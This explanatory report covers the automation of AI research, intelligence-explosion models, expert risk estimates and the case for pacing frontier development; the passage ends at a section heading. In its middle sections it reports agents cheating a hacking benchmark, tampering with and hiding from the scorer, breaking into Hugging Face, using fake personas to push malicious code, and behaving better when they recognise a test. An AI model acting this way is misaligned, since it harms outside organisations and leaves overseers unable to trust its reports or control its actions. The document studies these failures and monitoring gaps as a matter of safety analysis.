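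Automation could vastly expand the AI research workforce. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. A model uses around 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person one working day, so those computers could do the daily work of some 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ. The estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, and it assumes that AI as good as an expert researcher would cost no more to run than today's models.

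More researchers don't guarantee ever faster progress, because the easy discoveries come first. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, illustrates this with a toy model. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. The same computers can then run two AIs, which write two papers a month. What happens next depends on how many papers each further doubling takes:

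| | Papers for each doubling | AIs at work | Months for each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research gets harder quickly | 2, 6, 18 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Research gets harder slowly | 2, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

In the first row, each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the last, and progress peters out. In the second, each takes three-quarters as long as the last. Any number of doublings would then take no more than eight months in total, so the model must stop being accurate before then.

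Forethought expresses the difference as one number, r, the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. (A gain in ability counts as a doubling if it adds as much to AI's output as doubling efficiency would.) Each further doubling of software requires the total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), but twice as many AIs are now doing the work, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Progress therefore speeds up if r is above 1, slows down if r is below 1, and keeps the same pace if r is exactly 1.

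Suppose the first doubling after AI takes over all the research takes 30 days. If r is 0.7, the next four take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, take about 300 days. If r is 3, the next four take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days, and the same improvement takes 73 days.

Even the slower case, a 30-fold gain in a year, would be fast. Forethought thinks it may be similar to the current growth in the capacity of the best AI, which also draws on more and better chips, and it would start from AI that could already replace human researchers. But both cases depend heavily on their starting point, a first doubling in 30 days. Forethought estimated in 2025 that software efficiency doubled about every six months, so this starting point assumes that full automation has already made research six times as fast. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence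 explosion be* treats this initial speed-up as a separate unknown.

### What could hold it back

The available estimates put r above 1, but the estimates are uncertain. Chan and colleagues use figures for three fields of AI research, with central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 and 90 percent ranges that run from as low as 0.4 to as high as 3.2. Using the average of the central estimates, and assuming that AI has automated all AI research, they calculate that progress would be ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

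That calculation makes a generous assumption. The averages imply that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by about 2.6, although Chan and colleagues themselves list duplicated effort among the things that slow research down. If doubling the workforce only doubled the rate, the same r would give a tenfold speed-up after about 23 months. A bigger doubt is that the estimates come from years in which researchers had more and more computing power, so some of the progress attributed to ideas may have come from chips. When Forethought holds hardware fixed, its best guess for r falls from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2, a range in which progress could either accelerate explosively or fizzle out.

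Whether software alone can produce an intelligence explosion depends largely on how big experiments have to be. If useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that it can't. Better algorithms wouldn't help, because they would reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the same proportion. But small experiments sometimes predict large-scale results. OpenAI forecast certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

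Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people took as long as ever over the remaining tenth, research could go at most ten times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates two kinds of progress. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, while more capable software reduces the number of tasks that only people can do. In this model, research capacity grows in the long run at the slower of the two rates, because extra AI researchers are of little use if they have to wait for people to finish the remaining tasks.

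The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the whole idea of an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues suggest that his *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) might be one of the strongest pieces on that side. He thinks the claim is extraordinary enough to need much better evidence than its supporters have offered. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that a single slow step can hold up everything else, that chips face physical limits, and that exponential growth in computing power has produced much slower growth in ability, in chess for example. The last point depends on how ability is measured. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that chess ratings are logarithmic, so progress that looks linear in ratings looks exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad is right that returns diminish, but r already accounts for this.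 Whether they diminish fast enough to stop an explosion has to be measured, and the measurements so far are mild evidence that they don't.

Ord raises a different difficulty, the time it takes to go around the loop once, which he calls the generation time. Infinitely many cycles can fit into a finite period only if the generation time keeps shrinking toward zero. For example, if AI took two years to double the speed of computers, one year to double it again, then six months, and so on, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. If the generation time has a minimum, only a limited number of cycles fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount. Ord thinks a minimum is likely, since training a model or building a chip factory will always take some time. He suggests growth would speed up for a while, settle at a fast but steady exponential rate, and then level off.

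This rules out infinite progress, but progress could still be very fast. Even if every doubling required a new model that took at least a month to train, software could double up to 12 times a year and become about 4,000 times better. Ord warns that even a tenfold speed-up without an explosion would fit a decade of progress into each year and bring many of the same dangers. He also thinks measurements over a limited period couldn't confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the growth, because faster growth at one stage can make up for slower growth at another.

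### How fast AI was moving in 2026

The companies' own figures show AI rapidly taking over work from people. AI wrote a few percent of the code that Anthropic approved in January 2025 and more than 80 percent by May 2026. Lines of code are a poor measure of research. A better one is the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking this share, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

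OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) cautions that overall progress probably won't speed up as much as such figures suggest, because research has many other bottlenecks. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

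METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's research in October and also found that it had sped up. The company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). That is a big change, but smaller than one might expect from agents that do most of the coding, which fits the idea that other steps hold research back. Competition makes the finding hard for the public to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep other AI developers from getting information that could speed them up.

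METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. It used to double roughly every seven months, or grow about threefold a year. Since 2024 it has doubled about every three months, or grown about 16-fold a year. Models are nearing the limit of the test, because its longest tasks take a person 16 hours and METR says it can't estimate horizons beyond that. Ord adds that the measure mostly tracks reliability. A model with an infinite time horizon would never fail at this kind of computer task, but it might still learn slowly or lack original ideas.

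New models also arrive quickly. OpenAI was promoting GPT-5.6 in July 2026, launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. At about two months per model, three would come out in the six months that testers once had for GPT-4. Version numbers don't show how much a model has changed, and frequent small changes are easier to test than rare large ones. But testers will stay a little behind if each new model comes out while they are still studying the last one.

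### When AI might do all the research

Company forecasts cluster around 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" was likely if the known relationship between computing power and ability held for another year or two. Chan and colleagues project that if METR's time horizon keeps doubling every three months, AI will be able to carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. They say the possibility of fully automating AI research within a few years deserves to be taken seriously.

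Researchers in the wider field have given much later dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Another question was whether AI that did nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median answer, unchanged since 2016, was that this was about as likely as not. Across several questions, though, the typical respondent didn't expect such an acceleration.

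The dates are about 20 years apart partly because they refer to different events. AI could automate AI research, which happens on computers and gives quick feedback, long before it outperformed people at nearly everything. The survey also predates models trained to reason at length and the agents that now write most of the code at leading companies, and Rendall and colleagues note that estimates have fallen quickly in recent years. There is reason to doubt the earlier dates too, because most come from companies that need investors to believe in them, and OpenAI's is a target rather than a forecast. But by its own measurements, OpenAI met its previous target in the month it had set. A government planning for the next few years would be unwise to rely on the survey's date of 2047.

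### Why speed is a danger in itself

Speed matters partly because much of what keeps a technology safe takes a certain amount of time, however fast the technology moves. If AI progressed ten times as fast as it does now, a five-week outside evaluation would span about a year of progress at today's pace. A law that took three years to pass would span 30 years of progress.

Alignment research has the best chance of keeping up, because AI can do some of it. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have already beaten human experts on one safety research problem, and OpenAI gives help with alignment as a reason for automating research. But people would have to trust safety work done by systems that sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done, and checking that work takes human time. As people do less of the research, they may also lose the skill to notice when something is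 wrong. A misaligned model could also pass its flaws on to its successors.

Security and law have less to gain from AI. Chan and colleagues give the example that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. Legal and physical safeguards can take years to establish. Amodei wrote in June that Congress can take several years to act, and he worried that even the steps governments were then taking were at least a year behind the technology.

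Fast progress also removes chances to learn. Ord notes that if each new model is a much bigger step than the last, society never gets to see the moderately harmful mistakes of moderately powerful AI. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, describes safety as a series of deadlines. At each stage, developers need enough time to make sure the AI they build next won't destroy humanity. Extra time at an early stage helps only if they can use it to prepare for later ones.

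Skeptics reply that procurement, production and adoption are slow even for brilliant ideas. New drugs, for example, typically spend seven or eight years in the approval process. Slow adoption would give workers and institutions more time to adjust. But it would offer less protection against loss of control, because companies use their newest models in their own research before anyone else can use them. It would also delay many of the benefits of faster AI, which weakens the case for hurrying.

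### What an extra year or two would buy

In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the largest AI models. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this made little sense then, because nobody had a good answer to what they would do with it. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of serious deception or hacking. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do these things, and sometimes do them without being asked, so researchers can now study the problems directly.

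Amodei says he changed his mind about slowing down because of AI's acceleration since about the summer of 2026, which he attributes mainly to AI's growing role in building AI, and because OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face during a test. He now believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. Companies would use the time to study how their models go wrong, fix what they find and build safeguards, and outside evaluators would confirm the results. The public would also have longer to decide how it wants AI to be used.

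His account of 2023 is convincing for alignment research but less so for everything else. Governments could improve data center security and prepare for engineered diseases without a capable model to study, and both take years. Amodei partly answers this in his June essay, where he argues that laws written in 2023 or 2024 could have missed the real dangers because nobody yet knew what form they would take. That is a good reason to delay detailed rules, but not to delay preparations that would be useful whatever form the dangers took.

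People also disagree about whether a year or two is now enough. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this would take many years of slower progress. He doesn't think anyone is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI doing some of the safety research. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how long the work will take, so there is reason not to fix a period in advance.

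OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a way around this. In September, his *An Alien Mind* (2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination, and he later proposed that companies adopt common limits on how capable their models may become. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the proposal. A company would cross each limit only after its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone, so the length of the delay would depend on how long the safety work took. The limits would rest partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before further training teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions.

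The companies have done much less so far. Anthropic has promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei's essay presents this as an experiment and a small first step. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls it hopelessly inadequate and imagines six more generations of models once self-improvement takes off. At 14 days each, the waiting periods would total 12 weeks, far less than a year or two.

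### How much of the speed comes from rivalry with China

Much of this speed would probably exist without China, because the leading American companies are also competing with one another. AI companies are investing a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program did combined, according to Chan and colleagues. Even a company with no competitors would want AI to write its code, because that is cheaper, but it would have less reason to rely on AI before checking its results.

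Fear of China more clearly affects how far the companies are willing to slow down. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he wants American companies to slow down without giving up their lead. Lifland would pause now and try to negotiate with China. But if China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have American companies resume development as slowly as they could without losing. Though they disagree about much else, both think the speed of Chinese developers limits how slowly American ones can safely go. Nobody has measured how much this fear speeds up AI progress.

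If AI automates AI research, a lead of a few months could become hard to recover from. Suppose an American company is three months ahead of its Chinese rival and automates its research first, so that it moves ten times as fast while the rival keeps its old pace. Three months later it would be 30 months ahead. Chinese companies have kept up partly by learning from released American models, but they would learn much less from models that an American company kept for its own research. The prospect of such a lead would give both countries a stronger reason to hand their research to AI before they knew how to oversee it.

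## Why a catastrophe from losing control cannot be ruled out

Handing research to AI is dangerous if the AI might do things that its developers don't want and can't stop. The argument that this could end in catastrophe has four steps:

1. Capable AI systems sometimes pursue aims that nobody gave them.
2. Developers have no reliable way to detect this or to train it away.
3. More capable systems can do more damage when it happens.
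4. So nobody can rule out that a very capable system would cause a catastrophe.

Testers saw such unwanted aims repeatedly in 2026, and there is good evidence that current methods can miss them. The claim about damage extrapolates from small incidents to systems that don't exist yet. The conclusion is modest because it includes no probability, and people who accept it still disagree about what to do.

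Researchers had reasons to expect this behavior before they saw it. Developers train an AI system by rewarding results that score well, rather than writing its aims into it directly, and a system can score well by doing the task or by fooling whatever does the scoring. Some intermediate goals, such as gathering information, gaining access to more computers and avoiding interruption, also help with almost any task, an idea researchers call instrumental convergence. An AI doesn't have to be conscious or resent anyone to pursue these goals.

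### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a secret code. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to seal it off from other systems.

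Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that on July 8, an agent that had concluded its exercise had no legitimate solution set up a message board on OpenAI's internal systems. About 1,200 agents eventually used it to help one another cheat, and within four hours they had a method that worked on every exercise. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, but the agents spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked, tamper with it, and cover up signs of cheating in the records of their actions.

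The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this effort. About 700 agents took part. They obtained data and tried to get deeper into the company's systems, most often to learn more about the scorer. Others wanted the solutions to particular exercises, or passwords and computers that the group could share. These are the kinds of intermediate goals that instrumental convergence predicts. One agent, however, looked at what the others were doing, judged it malicious and stayed out. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the rest, which doesn't fit the common picture of an AI that protects itself above all.

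Nobody was hurt, and Amodei describes the economic damage as minimal. Most of the activity came from what OpenAI describes as an internal research prototype it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, accounted for roughly 5 percent of it.

People disagree about how much this episode shows. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, and had given them some exercises that they may have had no honest way to solve, so it isn't surprising that they hacked something. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) objects that the word "rogue" makes software sound like a person and hides more important issues. The investigators also found that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, and that their tricks were mostly meant to fool the scorer. These points count against calling the episode a rebellion, but the argument about losing control does not depend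 on one, because the agents, in pursuit of a test score, attacked a company that nobody had asked them to attack.

It is harder to say how typical that week was. Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days and studied about 1,300 transcripts. Their agreement with OpenAI covered what the agents did, mostly between July 7 and 13, although agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13. The agreement excluded the company's safeguards and the full extent of the break-in. The investigators couldn't question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models to read the transcripts, and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack.

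OpenAI has monitors that read the reasoning its models write down as they work. These monitors would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in, but OpenAI wasn't running them during the tests. Optimists can point out that a known method could have caught the problem, and pessimists can point out that a leading company wasn't using it.

### The British test and Anthropic's own incidents

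In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident with Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It left their internet access on, as it normally did at the time, and the safeguards that stop Anthropic's public models from hacking were off.

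The institute ran this exercise 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reported that Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. Those 17 actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reported that the agent then invented fake people to pressure the maintainer into approving the code. The institute says no harm resulted.

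Mythos 5 may have treated everything it found online as part of the exercise. The institute tested that explanation by replaying the scenario and telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks didn't fall, although the model often classified such an attack as harmful when asked separately. This suggests that teaching an AI what people consider wrong may not be enough to make it safe, because this model attacked despite often giving the right answer.

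Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they also said more often that they were being tested, and that the institute and Anthropic disagree about which change matters. If better training explains the improvement, developers are learning to fix the problem. If the models behave better because they recognize a test, they might still attack when they think they are not being tested.

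*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four further cases that Anthropic found in its own records, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. The test instructions said that there was no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open. Anthropic told Congress that these cases were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and weren't evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that position, as *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted. The error let the models reach real systems but doesn't fully explain why they broke into them.

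Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, which is evidence that such events are rare in its records. However, its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the set that contained the fourth case. Other companies have had incidents too. Early in 2026, METR studied how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use agents internally, and The Decoder reported that METR documented dozens of cases across the major companies.

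The first step of the argument therefore rests on observation, but the observations are limited. The models cheated and hacked to complete tasks that people had given them, and the most serious cases came from hacking tests with safeguards turned off. These incidents don't show that any model had a lasting plan to gain power for its own sake.

### Why passing the tests is weak reassurance

Failures that leave an obvious trace, such as a break-in, are easier to catch than flaws in ordinary work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems as improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well, especially where results are hard to check. Having another copy of the AI review the work helps only up to a point. This account is one group's impression rather than a measurement, but it is what one would expect from training that rewards whatever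 impresses the grader.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the most detailed public attempt to show that a frontier model is safe. It argues, roughly, that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities from testers, that the expected harm from the flaws Anthropic knows about is low, and that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed a severe flaw that affects a model's behavior everywhere. It adds that if a model does try something harmful, monitoring and other safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe.

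Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model had a severe, pervasive flaw that nobody had noticed. Much therefore depends on its judgment that such a flaw is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this judgment with experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, a review of how it trained the current ones, and tests of their behavior. None of these is conclusive. Together they would be strong evidence if they were independent, but they may not be. A model that behaved well only when it recognized a test could pass the current tests, and an earlier model that did the same would have left a misleadingly good record. The limitations Anthropic lists include undetected awareness of testing, hidden abilities, and sudden changes as models get larger.

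Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In October, METR reviewed that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

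The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. METR says Anthropic removed nothing and that none of the conclusions changed. A company that wanted only flattering reviews would probably have blocked this one, so the veto is less of a concern here than it might be elsewhere.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May. It agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence, including its own tests, showed that the model couldn't do such work.

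The argument that models are safe because of what they can't do gets weaker with every new model. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By November, METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If developers can't show that a model is well aligned, and soon can't show that it is too weak to do serious harm, they will need safeguards that work even against a capable, misaligned model.

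### From a cheated test to a catastrophe

Amodei argues that a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could have done catastrophic damage. In September he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation for this estimate, and even that much damage would fall well short of mass death or a permanent loss of human control. To cause either, the AI would have to keep running on computers its developers couldn't shut down, gain enough money or human help to act in the physical world, and withstand governments trying to stop it.

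Nobody has seen an AI do all this, and the July agents had no reason to try. A system pursuing a good test score might attack the scorer, but going further would do little to raise its score. The usual reply is that companies are giving agents longer and broader tasks, and an agent that runs a business or a research program for months could find many uses for money, computing power and freedom from interruption. A superintelligence would also be better than people at finding ways around obstacles, so people's inability to describe a workable plan for it is only weak evidence that no such plan exists. This reply may well be right, but it is hard to test and should count for less than the incidents.

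The damage from AI misbehavior depends on how often models misbehave and how much harm each instance can cause. If training reduces how often they misbehave faster than new abilities increase the harm, the overall danger could fall even as AI improves. The newer Claude models might be an example. But a single loss of control might be enough to cause a catastrophe, so a fall in average damage would be less reassuring than it is for risks like car crashes.

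### What experts think the probability is

The largest survey on this question, conducted in 2023, covered 2,778 AI researchers. Different groups of researchers answered differently worded questions about the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power by the human species. One version was about future AI advances in general, another added a limit of 100 years, and the last was about human inability to control advanced AI.

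In a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The participants included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events.

| People asked | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 5% | 16% |
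| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, from inability to control AI | 10% | 19% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | – |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | – |

The researchers' means are two to three times their medians because a minority gave very high answers. The wording of the question also affected the answers. The median was twice as high for a catastrophe from losing control of AI as for a catastrophe from AI of any kind, even though the second includes the first and so must be at least as likely. The researchers were probably not reporting careful calculations, and the exact figures deserve little trust. The answers also predate the incidents of 2026, so they are better evidence of what experts used to think than of the risk now.

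Estimates of the risk vary partly because they multiply uncertain numbers. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six conditions. He gave a 65 percent chance that people would be able to build the relevant kind of AI, and 80 percent that they would have strong incentives to do so. He put a 40 percent chance on aligned systems being much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive, 65 percent on some misaligned systems seeking power in very harmful ways, 40 percent on this power-seeking growing until humanity lost control, and 95 percent on that being an existential catastrophe. Each figure assumes that the earlier conditions hold, and together they multiply to about 5 percent. Someone who considered every condition half as likely would get 0.08 percent, so two people can differ by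 a factor of about 60 overall while differing by only a factor of two on each condition. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

Experts also start from different ideas of what AI is. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a later survey of 111 AI experts, found that some saw AI as a controllable tool and others as an agent that people might fail to control. Although 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence. The least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to read about them.

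More discussion doesn't seem to settle the matter. In another Forecasting Research Institute project, published in 2024, people chosen for being worried or skeptical about AI risk spent weeks debating one another. Afterward, the median worried participant still gave an existential catastrophe by 2100 a 20 percent chance, while the median skeptic gave it 0.12 percent. They disagreed mainly about the long run, and few events in the next several years would have changed their minds much.

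### Whether "cannot be ruled out" is a reason to act

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they point out that an insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, but no past events resemble human extinction by AI. There is also no well-tested theory for calculating the probability, whereas there is one for asteroid strikes. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgment, and they can't show that it is accurate for events this rare and this far away.

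The incidents of 2026 don't show how often a far more capable system would cause a catastrophe. Mythos 5 acted against real targets in about a fifth of its runs in the British test, while Anthropic's first search found three break-ins in 141,000 transcripts. The rates differ so much because the situations do. Kapoor and Narayanan are right that nobody should treat the researchers' 5 percent estimate as a measurement, but their objection applies equally to low estimates. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent has no better foundation, and a government that doesn't know the probability can't assume that it is negligible.

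Another objection is that this reasoning could stop any technology, but the argument about AI relies on more than the bare possibility of catastrophe. Before the Large Hadron Collider began operating in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole that could swallow the Earth. Physicists could answer that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth and other bodies in space with at least as much energy for billions of years without destroying them. AI developers have no comparable argument. They have seen milder versions of the failure in question, and METR found that the best available case for safety couldn't confidently exclude misalignment.

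The objection still limits the argument. Slowing AI could also lead to a catastrophe, for instance by delaying a defense against a pandemic or by letting a dictatorship gain a decisive advantage, and this can't be ruled out either. When both courses of action have terrible possible outcomes, showing that a catastrophe is possible isn't enough to choose between them. People who want to slow down need to show that doing so would reduce the total danger, which involves comparing how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be.

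Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and think people can keep control of it with ordinary tools such as audits, monitoring, restricted access and emergency shutoffs. They argue that an AI would have to work reliably in minor jobs before anyone gave it an important one, so one that disastrously misinterpreted its instructions would fail early. They consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, and warn that drastic measures against it, such as restricting powerful AI to a few developers, could make society more fragile by concentrating power. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure.

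The Hugging Face incident supports part of this view. To catch its agents early, OpenAI needed only to turn on monitors it already had, not to make a breakthrough in alignment. But the incident shows a gap in the idea that AI must earn trust before it gets an important job. The main model was a prototype that OpenAI was testing and never meant to release, so no customer had had a chance to reject it. The ordinary controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would therefore have to apply inside the companies, from the start of training.

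Monitoring every test, sealing off experimental agents and letting outside investigators question the models after an incident seem justified even for someone who considers a catastrophe very unlikely. These measures cost little compared with building the models, and the information they produce would be useful whoever is right about the risk. A general slowdown costs much more, and justifying it takes more than being unable to rule out a catastrophe.

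### What racing adds

Developers would face this risk even without a race. Systems that learn from rewards would still find shortcuts, and a single careful company could still overlook a flaw. No one has shown that competition caused the failures of 2026. OpenAI's missing monitors and Anthropic's configuration error might have been simple mistakes of a kind that companies without rivals also make. Amodei claims only that commercial pressure can make such risks "more acute".

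Racing is more clearly harmful after a warning. Moody describes another incident, in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to use as a message board and impersonated one of its administrators. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public. Whatever OpenAI's reason, competing companies have good commercial reasons to keep such incidents secret, since the details can embarrass them or help their rivals. Other developers then can't learn from the mistake. Secrecy would probably be worse in a race between governments, which could classify an incident and refuse to admit outside investigators.

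A race also shortens the time before models become capable of serious harm, which would remove METR's main reason for judging the risk low.

Finally, a race means that more than one project has to keep control of its system. If an American and a Chinese project each had a 5 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence, and their failures were unrelated, there would be a 9.75 percent chance that at least one would fail. The combined risk would be lower if both used similar methods and so tended to fail together, or if the first to succeed could stop the other from making a mistake. It would be higher if each took more risks because of the other. Winning the race wouldn't protect either country if the other's developers lost control of their system.

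## How fast change would disrupt work, institutions and politics

Even AI that stayed under human control could do great harm if it changed society faster than people could adjust. Workers take years to train for a new occupation, and companies and legislatures also reorganize slowly. Critics of racing argue that competition with China leaves less time to adjust and gives politicians an excuse not to prepare. By the end of 2026, some signs suggested that AI was disrupting office work, but most had other possible explanations, so the argument depends largely on how much the change speeds up.

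### Why the same change does more harm when it comes quickly

Suppose a technology eliminates half of the jobs in an occupation that employs 100 people, with ages evenly spread over a 40-year career. Two or three of them retire each year. How many of the rest have to find other work depends on how long the change takes:

| Years until half the jobs are gone | Retire | Must find other work | Openings for new workers |
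|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 38 | 0 |
| 10 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 20 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 75 | 0 | 25 |

If the occupation shrinks over 30 years, it can do so by taking on fewer young people, and nobody has to lose a job. But if it shrinks over five years, more than a third of the workers have to leave, and they all look for new jobs at about the same time. Real workers also change occupations by choice, which would make the five-year decline somewhat less painful.

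Changing occupations is often slow. *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations may need to move to new jobs in the next decade. The estimate ranges from 6 million to 16 million, depending on how quickly employers adopt automation and how that affects demand for labor. Only about one in seven of these workers could move with little or no retraining, and roughly 85 percent of growing jobs require a credential or certification. AI might help people study for a nursing license, but they would still need time with patients.

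### What happened when Chinese imports surged

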